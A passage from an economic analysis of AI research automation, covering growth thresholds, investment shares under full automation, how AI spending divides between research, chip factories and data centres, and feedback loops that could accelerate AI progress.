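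OpenAI's results are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) reports more recent figures, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs AI models.

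Even partial automation seems to be speeding up research. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

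None of these figures measures *f* exactly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking a closer measure, the share of AI research spending that goes to capital instead of people. In the growth model, AI's share of an activity's labour spending equals the fraction of the work that AI does. But real research budgets also cover computing used to run experiments, so a high capital share wouldn't prove that AI had replaced researchers.

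### What bottlenecks would change

The condition assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. Under this assumption, if AI can do 5% of the work, each doubling of the AI workforce raises the activity's output by the same percentage as the one before. With a lower elasticity, human bottlenecks would make the percentage gain shrink with each doubling. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider it an important part of the economics of AI. They argue that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

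The next table shows how fast is fast enough, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and the same level of automation in every activity. It applies the growth condition to what extra AI workers still contribute as their number grows.

| AI workers on each task AI can do, compared with people on each remaining task | Fraction of tasks AI must do for growth to keep accelerating |
|---|---|
| The same number | 13% |
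| 10 times as many | 60% |
| 100 times as many | 94% |

The threshold therefore starts at 13% and rises. By the time AI workers outnumber people a hundred to one on comparable tasks, AI must be able to do nearly everything.

Bottlenecks would also undermine the six-year result, which leaves them out. In that simulation, AI does all software research, so human labor is not a bottleneck there. AI does only 5% of the work in other activities, and with an elasticity of 0.5, an AI workforce 100 times larger would cut the contribution from those activities to about a hundredth of its original size. The left side of the condition would fall from 1.33 to almost exactly 1. Whether growth kept accelerating would then depend on whether the returns to software research were slightly above or below 1, and estimates include values both above and below 1.

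### Would investors keep the share constant?

A fixed investment rate is convenient for finding the threshold, but it poorly describes how people would behave during an explosion. In the simulation, AI does 5% of the work in production and labour earns 60% of output, so AI earns 3% of output from production. That share stays the same however many chips the economy adds. Spending 25% of output a year on hardware that earns 3% of output in production makes sense only if the research done on it is enormously valuable, and companies might capture only part of that value.

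If AI could do half of all production tasks, 30% of output would go to AI, and investing 25% might be reasonable. The model uses the same rate in both cases. It also includes no extra cost for building quickly, whereas on GATE's default cost curve, doubling the speed of an already rapid expansion costs about 16 times as much, which would delay the acceleration considerably.

People might also save less, because under GATE's rule they would want a return of nearly 50% a year when consumption per person grows by 30%. For the argument that changes in saving wouldn't prevent explosive growth, the paper cites *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of how full automation would affect the economy.

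The one-variable example supports that view as long as the investment rate stays above some minimum. With *p* at 1.5, a single cut in the rate from 25% to 5% would make the wait five times as long, but growth would still accelerate. To hold growth steady, the rate would have to halve every time *X* quadrupled. After *X* had grown 256-fold, a 25% rate would have fallen to about 1.6%. People would have to invest an ever smaller part of their income in a technology that kept getting more productive. Regulation or a shortage of sites and power could force the rate down that far, but it is hard to see why investors would choose to cut it so much.

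## An economy in which machines can do all the work: how high the share could go

If machines could do every kind of work, a shortage of workers would no longer hold back output. People would then decide how much to invest by weighing consumption now against owning more machines later. In a standard economic model of that choice, with plausible inputs, people invest roughly 40% to 60% of output, compared with about 27% today. These percentages cover all machines and buildings, including robots and factories, so investment in AI itself would be only part of the total.

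### When compute can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies the long run of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy machines need.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing food or energy is bottleneck work, while hospitality and literature may be supplementary. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. If it did only half of these tasks, that half would keep expanding while the human half stood still, so extra compute would be worth more in the human half. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

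Leaving aside that remaining human work, output becomes

output = *A* × (compute + compute needed to replace all human workers)

where *A* is the output from one unit of compute. The second term in the brackets is fixed, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. Wages can't exceed the cost of the compute that would do the same job, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Once machines supply 99 times as much as people do, labour earns at most 1% of output.

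The world's computers still have far less capacity than its human workforce. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the low end, four billion workers have 40,000 times the computing capacity of the world's machines. If machine capacity kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently, it would close that gap in about nine years, but keeping up that pace depends on a rising investment share.

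Even if nearly all income went to the owners of compute, they could spend most of it on consumer goods instead of reinvesting it in chips. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so his model has no investment share. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider this an important gap and urge economists to model the production of compute. They point out that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, doubling the amount of computing would require buying twice as much hardware.

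### How much the owners would reinvest

Suppose $1 of machines produces *A* dollars of output a year without workers. Trammell and Korinek interpret *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If *A* = 0.5, a machine takes two years to build a copy of itself.

The choice also depends on the depreciation rate *δ* and on the two preferences behind GATE's required return, impatience (*ρ*) and the dislike of uneven consumption (*θ*). Setting the return on machines, after depreciation, equal to the required return gives

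*A* − *δ* = *ρ* + *θ* × growth

growth = (*A* − *δ* − *ρ*) ÷ *θ*

The stock of machines is worth 1/*A* years of output, so by the identity from the first section

investment share = (growth + *δ*) ÷ *A*

The table uses 10% depreciation and 2% impatience.

| *θ* | Growth at *A* = 0.5 | Share at *A* = 0.2 | Share at *A* = 0.5 | Share at *A* = 5 | Limit for very large *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
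| 1 | 38% | 90% | 96% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 19% | 70% | 58% | 51% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 63% | 45% | 35% | 33% |

(The growth rates are continuously compounded, so 19% is about 21% over a full year.)

As machines become very productive, the share approaches 1/*θ*. If *θ* is 2 or 3, the share falls toward this limit even though growth speeds up, because a smaller fraction of output goes to replacing worn-out machines. Replacement takes half of all output when *A* is 0.2 but 2% when *A* is 5. Over the same range, net investment, which enlarges the stock of machines, rises from 20% of output to 49% if *θ* is 2.

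Trammell and Korinek expect growth to keep accelerating even if people change how much they save, because the share settles near 1/*θ* as technology raises *A*, instead of falling towards zero. Lower saving could stop the acceleration only if *θ* kept rising without limit, and fast enough, as people got richer. Trammell and Korinek don't give a figure for the investment share.

GATE's *θ* of 1.45 gives a limit of 69%, far above the 24% its planner invests while AI can do only a tenth of all tasks.

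### What *θ* means and how large it is

Ignoring impatience, someone who gives up $1 today for a payment that arrives when they are twice as rich would want at least $2 back if their *θ* is 1, $4 if it is 2, and $8 if it is 3.

Economists estimate *θ* from how households respond to interest rates. When the rate rises by one percentage point, people postpone some spending, and their consumption growth rises by 1/*θ* percentage points. Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, collected 2,735 estimates of this response from 169 published studies. The average is 0.5, which corresponds to a *θ* of 2.

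That average is probably too high. Imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the true value, but the published ones are systematically larger than precise estimates. Havranek concludes that researchers tend to leave out negative estimates, perhaps as many as three quarters of them. After correcting for this, he gets a response of 0.3 to 0.4 for households that own financial assets. That implies a *θ* between 2.5 and 3.3 and, at *A* = 0.5, an investment share between 50% and 43%. The largest response he considers compatible with the evidence is 0.8, which gives a share of 81%. Many economists still assume a *θ* of 1, so a share of 96% in a model may result from a convention that has little support in the data.

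At the other extreme, the corrected response in economy-wide data is about zero. People who responded this little would postpone almost no consumption, and investment would fall towards the 20% of output needed to replace existing capital.

Machine owners might be more willing to delay consumption than the average person. *Cross-country heterogeneity in intertemporal substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) found that households shift more of their consumption over time in rich countries and in countries where many people own stocks. This suggests a lower *θ* and a higher investment share. However, all these estimates come from economies with ordinary interest rates, and nobody knows how people would respond to the safe 40% annual return that machines earn in the example.

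### The race between automation and accumulation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) derive the same limiting share and also model how an economy reaches it. They use a *θ* of 2 and assume people are slightly more impatient, discounting the future at 4% a year, which gives growth of 18% a year. They don't report the resulting investment share, but their formula gives 56%.

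As in GATE, AI takes over the easiest tasks first and people move to the rest. A unit of machines does the same work as a unit of labour on any task AI can do. A unit of labour earns more than a unit of machines as long as there is less labour on each human task than there are machines on each automated one. The simulated economy starts with 4.6 units of machines per worker. If that ratio didn't change, labour would stop earning more once AI could do 82% of tasks.

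Investment postpones that moment because it makes machines more plentiful relative to people. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, investment cannot keep up if AI takes over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages then fall to the return on a machine, and labour's share of income goes to zero. If automation is slower, wages can keep growing indefinitely. In their scenario where AI reaches full automation within five years, wages collapse after about three years.

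AI's share of total investment could be highest during this transition. Korinek and Suh consider a sudden advance that makes many tasks automatable before anyone has built the compute for them. Compute then earns a much higher return than other machines, and for a while all investment goes into it. As compute accumulates, its return falls to the same level as that of other machines, and new investment spreads across all kinds of machines again. A boom in which nearly every investor buys chips could therefore be temporary, even if total investment remains a high share of output.

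### Land, energy and materials

The calculation so far assumes that everything production needs can be built. Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo's result fails if growth also depends on resources such as rare earths, space and energy, unless AI can replace those too. Restrepo accepts that scarce resources would weaken some of his conclusions, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

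With a fixed resource, part of the income goes to its owners and the investment share becomes

investment share = machines' share of income × (growth + *δ*) ÷ (*δ* + *ρ* + *θ* × growth)

The second part of the formula is the fraction of machine income that owners reinvest. The next table applies it to several economies with 10% depreciation, 2% impatience and a *θ* of 2. Unless stated otherwise, technology raises the output from given inputs by 1% a year.

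| Economy | Machines' share of income | Growth | Investment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to today's | 33% | 1.5% | 26% |
| Machines do everything, no fixed resource, no technological progress (*A* = 0.5) | 100% | 19% | 58% |
| Machines do everything, land earns 5% | 95% | 20% | 55% |
| The same, but technological progress stops | 95% | 0% | 79% |
| People earn half of all income | 50% | 2% | 38% |

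Land that earns 5% of income barely changes the investment share. Trammell and Korinek consider 5% a high estimate, since natural resources earn a smaller share today, and that share isn't noticeably rising. They calculate that automation would still raise long-run growth more than tenfold.

Investment can take a large share of output even after growth stops. In the fourth row, there is no technological progress and the fixed supply of land eventually ends growth, yet people invest 79% of output. They keep adding machines until the return falls to 2%, and by then the stock is so large that replacing worn-out machines takes most of output. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth also stops in the long run if minerals earn 10% of income, and their parameters imply that 64% of output then goes into replacement.

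The share would fall if resources became so scarce that their owners took most of the income. If machines earned only 20% of income in an economy that wasn't growing, investment would be about 17% of output. Trammell and Korinek consider such a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew as fast as output, at 19% a year, it would equal all of that energy in about 45 years. The 58% share in the second row could therefore last a few decades but is unlikely to be permanent.

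### Work that people want from people

Some work loses its value when a machine does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom spectators pay to see struggle and achieve. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers. Restrepo doubts that people will always prefer a human. He asks whether you would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew you perfectly and never got tired.

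Rising incomes could make human work more important by shifting demand towards services such as health care and education. Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's model leaves out this effect. They add that output could keep rising if AI automated enough tasks, even if it couldn't do all of them.

Physical work might also stay with people because it is hard to automate. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds to Restrepo's model an essential physical task that no amount of compute can do. Labour then keeps a constant share of income, half in his example, and the last row of the table shows the effect on investment. If the task can be automated but needs a very large amount of compute, labour keeps its half only for a time. In Bara's illustration, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. These dates mean little, since he assumes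 compute grows by only 22% a year and compares the whole world's compute with half a million workers.

The investment share depends on where human work is needed. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines can build more machines on their own, but consumer goods still need people. Suppose human labour accounts for half the value of consumer goods, and the other assumptions are as before, with a *θ* of 2. By their equations, investment would still be about 55% of output, compared with 38% if people were needed to build machines as well. This result holds only if machines can partly replace people in making consumer goods. If the two had to be used in nearly fixed proportions, extra machines would soon add almost nothing to consumption, and there would be little reason to build them.

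Society could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh find that wages grow fastest if AI takes over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, half the rate at which workers lose out to automation. This lowers output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output it could have had.

### Who owns the machines

The formulas treat everyone as one household that owns all the machines and receives all the income. In reality, automation moves income from workers to machine owners. If the owners save more of it than workers would, as in Caballero's model, this shift should raise investment. But Trammell and Korinek also cite models in which retirees hold most of the capital and spend it, and in those models the shift lowers investment.

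In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when machine owners can pay for further automation entirely from their own savings, a point they call "breakaway". Suppose owners receive half of all income and save 40% of it. Their savings then finance investment of 20% of output, which is just enough to replace worn-out machines if the stock is worth two years of output and 10% of it wears out each year. Further growth has to draw on workers' savings, which shrink if automation cuts wages, so rapid automation can undermine its own funding. After breakaway, automation no longer depends on workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman show that further automation can even strengthen owners' ability to fund it while reducing total output, provided it moves enough income to them.

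The investment share could then rise for decades. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that under full automation the people who save most will end up owning nearly everything, because their saving no longer pushes down the return on capital. For example, suppose two groups start with equal wealth in the economy where *A* is 0.5, and one reinvests 60% of its income and the other 40%. After 30 years the first group owns 95% of the machines, and the overall investment share has risen from 50% to 59%. The most patient investors would eventually determine the share, so calculating it from average estimates of *θ* may give too low a figure.

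Taxes could lower the investment share. Trammell thinks that only a global, highly progressive tax on capital or the income from it could prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous. If a tax took half of the return after depreciation and the government gave the money to households to spend, the investment share in the example with a *θ* of 2 would fall from 58% to 38%, and growth from 19% to 9%. Restrepo raises the possibility of treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns. A public owner that reinvested as much as private owners do could keep the share near 58%. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI firms might gain enough political power to decide such questions themselves.

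## How the money divides between research, chip factories and data centres

A country that invests 2% of its output in AI could spend the money mainly on research, on factories that make chips, or on data centres that serve customers. In 2026 the world is investing about 0.8% of its output in AI, almost all of it in data centres and the equipment inside them. Research at the five largest American developers costs roughly 0.1% of world output, and much of that is rent for the same data centres. Chip factories for AI probably account for less than 0.1%.

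### What AI companies spend on research

The newest figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025.

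OpenAI's spending shifted from research towards inference, which means running finished models, between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on research compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and $1.8 billion on inference, according to reports collected by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds a roughly even split in 2025, while another Epoch AI analysis puts inference at 40%.

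| Company and period | Research compute | Serving customers | Customers' share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $8–10 billion | $6–8 billion | 40–50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3 billion | under 33% |

Rapid sales growth doesn't necessarily shift compute from research to serving customers. Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast in early 2026, yet it used a larger share of its compute for research than it had the year before.

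Only a small part of research compute goes into the final training runs of released models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 10% for OpenAI in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. A growing part also runs AI that does research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

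### Research as a share of output

OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, which suggests the company is on course for about $30 billion for the year. If OpenAI devotes half of its compute to research and Anthropic 60%, the two together spend about $43 billion on research compute.

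The other large developers are Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI. By Epoch AI's median estimates, these three had slightly more than half of the five developers' combined compute at the end of 2025. If they devote a similar share of it to research as the other two, research compute at all five comes to around $90 billion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would add another $45 billion.

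| Research spending in 2026 | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at OpenAI and Anthropic | $43 billion | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| Compute at all five developers | $90 billion | 0.28% | 0.08% |
| Compute and pay at all five | $135 billion | 0.42% | 0.11% |

The last row may be too high, because the pay estimate dates from 2024 and compute budgets have grown faster than staff since then. Korinek and McKelvey's $110 billion for 2025 is larger than the compute figure here because it covers all American AI compute, much of which these five companies don't use.

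Most of this spending is rent for data centres that the investment figures already include. Only staff pay is left to add, and it would raise American AI investment from 1.9% of GDP to about 2.0%.

### Why most AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories

Epoch AI measures the world's compute in Nvidia H100 chips. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The five leading developers used about 6 million, or 38% of those running.

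Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their AI laboratories use only around half of that. Google rents much of its capacity to cloud customers, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users' feeds. Other chips are used by smaller developers training their own models, by the many companies running models that anyone can download, and for AI in images, biology and robotics.

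If the five developers devote about half of their compute to research, their research uses roughly a fifth of all AI compute in use. The total share used for research is higher, since smaller developers also do research.

The research share can rise for several years without total AI investment rising. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, their share starts at 20% and grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the world would have to more than double its AI capital expenditure annually. Even doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or 5–6% of world output.

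### From a data centre to a chip factory

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that racks of AI chips account for 57 cents of each dollar spent on a training campus. Dividing that amount further requires assuming that AI chips make up three quarters of a rack's price and that the chip designer keeps 70% of the chip price as gross margin, which is roughly what Nvidia has earned in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

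| Where a data-centre dollar goes | Cents |
|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and power | 32 |
| Networking, storage and other computing equipment | 11 |
| Other rack parts and assembly | 14 |
| Chip designer's gross margin | 30 |
| Memory for AI chips | 8 |
| Processors, packaging and other chip components | 5 |

On these assumptions, the companies that make the chips and their memory receive 13 cents of each dollar spent on a data centre. The chip designer's margin, which covers chip research, taxes and profit, is more than twice as large. If competition cut that margin from 70% to 35% of the chip's price, the same data centre would cost 23% less. AI investment could then fall as a share of economic output without anyone installing fewer chips. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips and probably pay lower margins already, so a larger share of their spending reaches the manufacturers.

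With world AI investment at $1 trillion, manufacturers receive about $130 billion. If they put a third of this back into factories and tools, they invest $43 billion, or 0.04% of world output. But a manufacturer whose sales are growing quickly needs to invest more. Suppose that $1 of factories and tools supports $1 of chip sales a year, and that 15% of it wears out or becomes obsolete annually. For sales to grow by 70% a year, about as fast as the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure, manufacturers must invest

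$130 billion × (70% + 15%) ≈ $110 billion

This estimate of investment in chip factories equals 0.09% of world output. It is probably too high, because manufacturers can move some existing capacity from other chips to AI chips, and part of the recent growth in sales reflects higher prices. If chip sales stopped growing, the same calculation would give only $20 billion. Investment in chip factories therefore varies much more than investment in data centres, which makes it risky for chip makers to expand.

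At the same ratio of factory to data-centre spending, GATE's AI investment share of 24% would put between 1% and 2.6% of world output into chip factories, and most of the money would still go to data centres.

### How construction time holds the share back

A chip factory typically takes about two years to reach production, so chip makers have to forecast demand that far ahead. If demand grows by 70% a year, it will be 2.9 times today's level when a new factory opens. To meet it, chip makers would need to have nearly twice their existing capacity under construction. If they prepared for growth of only 25% a year, they could supply about 1.6 times today's quantity.

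Data-centre builders could still spend 2.9 times as much in that case, but chip prices would rise by about 85%. The investment share would rise while the amount of computing grew far more slowly. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026 as supply tightened.

A shortage of a single component can limit the whole supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit, as the bottlenecks in 2025. More processor factories would have done little to increase the number of finished AI chips that year.

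### How much should go to research

Like GATE's planner, a company that divides its budget sensibly will move money around until the next dollar achieves the same everywhere. If 1% more spending on a use raises the result by *e* percent, an extra dollar there achieves *e* × result ÷ spending. Setting this equal for two uses gives

spending on use 1 ÷ spending on use 2 = *e*₁ ÷ *e*₂

For example, if 1% more compute speeds up research by 0.6% and 1% more staff speeds it up by 0.3%, a laboratory should spend twice as much on compute as on staff.

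The rule compares the value of the last dollar spent, which can be much lower than the average. On average, research seems to achieve more per dollar, since software efficiency has been improving about threefold a year for perhaps $135 billion of research, while roughly tripling the world's AI hardware in a year costs about $1 trillion. For additional spending, the two are nearly equal. Another $100 billion of hardware would add about 7% to the compute available at the end of the year, and another $100 billion of research would add about 9% to software efficiency if returns diminish as steeply as GATE assumes. That assumption is uncertain.

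The same rule gives the best research share in a semi-endogenous model, where ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI services depend on software efficiency multiplied by compute, and duplicated work doesn't reduce progress.

Spending 1% more on compute for customers raises this year's services by 1%. Spending 1% more on research raises efficiency by 1% of its yearly growth, and the gain carries over to later years. It fades because finding one idea early makes the next one harder to find. On a steady growth path, it fades at the rate at which research effort grows. Adding up the future gains, discounted at the required return, gives

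research ÷ deployment = *r* × *g* ÷ (required return − output growth + *g*)

Here *g* is the growth rate of research effort, and *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates *r* at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The table uses GATE's rule for the required return and sets *g* equal to the growth rate of output.

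| Returns to research (*r*) | Research share of AI spending, output grows by 3% a year | Same, output grows by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 13% | 22% |
| 1.07 | 26% | 40% |
| 2.52 | 45% | 61% |

Faster growth favours research because better software will serve a much larger market in later years, though the higher required return offsets part of this. A company that captured only half the value of its research would behave as if *r* were half as large, so its best share would be about 15% instead of 26%.

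Research uses an estimated fifth of the world's AI compute, or somewhat more, which is close to the 26% in the table. This is weak evidence that the current split is right, because the range for *r* is wide. The leading laboratories spend a much larger fraction on research than the table gives for slow growth, but they expect their markets to grow far faster than 3% a year.

### Can researchers replace compute?

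The best research share also depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other, companies should have used much more compute per employee as a result.

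In the first version of the model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with 2.58% more compute per employee. This suggests that the two replace each other easily.

However, companies might have bought more compute because useful experiments got bigger. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so researchers may need to test it at close to full size. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu count how many experiments each company could run at the size of a leading model, and they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

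Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first uses better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely.

Both versions use only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption matters most for the second version, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, which that version is supposed to measure. The −0.10 estimate is therefore weak evidence that compute is a strict bottleneck, though the worry is reasonable.

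The next table shows why the answer matters. In its example, a research budget is initially two thirds compute for experiments and one third pay, and AI then makes research labour ten times cheaper.

| | Elasticity of 2.58 | Elasticity of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the budget spent on experiments | 5% | 95% |
| Research achieved per dollar, compared with before | 5.2 times | 1.4 times |

Almost all of the budget goes to chips whether substitution between researchers and experiments is easy or impossible, since AI researchers run on chips too. The chips mostly run experiments if substitution is impossible. If it is easy, they mostly run AI researchers, and progress is much faster.

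If research labour kept getting ten times cheaper every five years while output grew by 3% a year, research's long-run share of AI spending would depend on how easily labour could replace compute. With an *r* of 1.07, the formula gives a share of about 49% if labour could do so easily. If it couldn't, cheaper labour would soon stop helping and the share would return to 26%.

### What outsiders cannot measure

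Researchers can use the equal-return rule to avoid some of this uncertainty. If a laboratory chooses its inputs well, the share of its research budget spent on each input shows how much that input contributes to progress. Even if it chooses badly, the shares show how much its managers believe each input contributes. Cunningham and colleagues have therefore listed figures that AI companies could publish.

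| Spending on research | What outsiders know | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year | How many of them do research |
| Compute for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Its share of the whole research budget, including pay |
| Running AI researchers | OpenAI's internal coding share grew 100-fold in six months | Any figure in dollars |
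| Training data | Very little | Spending by each laboratory |
| All research | Compute spending at several companies | Totals over time, and a price index that covers both falling compute prices and wages |

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate whether AI research already speeds itself up enough to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey. That is 9% a point, below the 15% required, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

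Their equations also imply a test based on budgets. Spending 1% more on running AI researchers should speed up research by 1% times that spending's share of the research budget, or 0.5% if the share is half. Older studies suggest that a one-point rise in the index has the same effect as 15–30% more AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues think the current share is low, but nobody outside the laboratories knows.

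Laboratories could cheaply collect some of the missing evidence by asking their managers how much faster work would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help show which of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is more accurate. An experiment that gave teams random amounts of staff and compute would be more reliable but expensive.

### Feedback loops that need different amounts of capital

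AI could speed up its own progress by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chips. Forethought estimates how likely each one alone would be to keep progress accelerating, assuming AI does all the work involved and people don't slow it down.

| What AI improves | Chance of sustained acceleration | Physical investment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | None beyond existing chips, unless experiments need more compute |
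| Chip technology | about 65% | New factory tools, and new chips to replace old ones |
| Chip production | about 80% | Robots, factories, data centres and power |

The loops that need more physical investment are also more likely to keep accelerating. Chip production is the most likely to do so because doubling the number of robots and factories doubles the rate at which they can build more, and any improvement in robot design raises that rate further. Scarce raw materials could reduce these gains, although innovation has more than made up for shortages in the past.

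Forethought starts with returns of about five for chip technology, the same figure that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use in their growth condition. Counting only researchers' work lowers this to three. Better chips also let developers train smarter AI, which might raise the figure to six, but it then falls to about four because ideas become harder to find. That is still well above the threshold of one.

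The estimate treats chip technology as purely intellectual work, but a new design has no effect until someone makes the chips. Suppose a new generation is four times as good and companies replace 30% of their chips each year. After one year, their total compute is only 1.9 times what it was. Replacing everything at once would cost more than three times the normal replacement budget.

Better software, by contrast, runs on chips that companies already own. AI investment could stay at 0.8% of world output while progress accelerated, as companies moved chips from serving customers to research. Tadepalli models this case with a fixed amount of compute and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. This acceleration requires AI both to do more research tasks and to get more done with each chip, because neither improvement can make up for the lack of the other. The model leaves out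 the compute needed for experiments, so it can't settle Whitfill and Wu's question.

Software progress might depend on new hardware in another way. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year in the largest models but only 1.5 times in small ones. If the best ideas help only at a larger scale, a software boom would slow without bigger data centres. The boom might also produce AI that is excellent at improving algorithms but not much better at other work. Economic output would then grow little, and those data centres would be harder to pay for.
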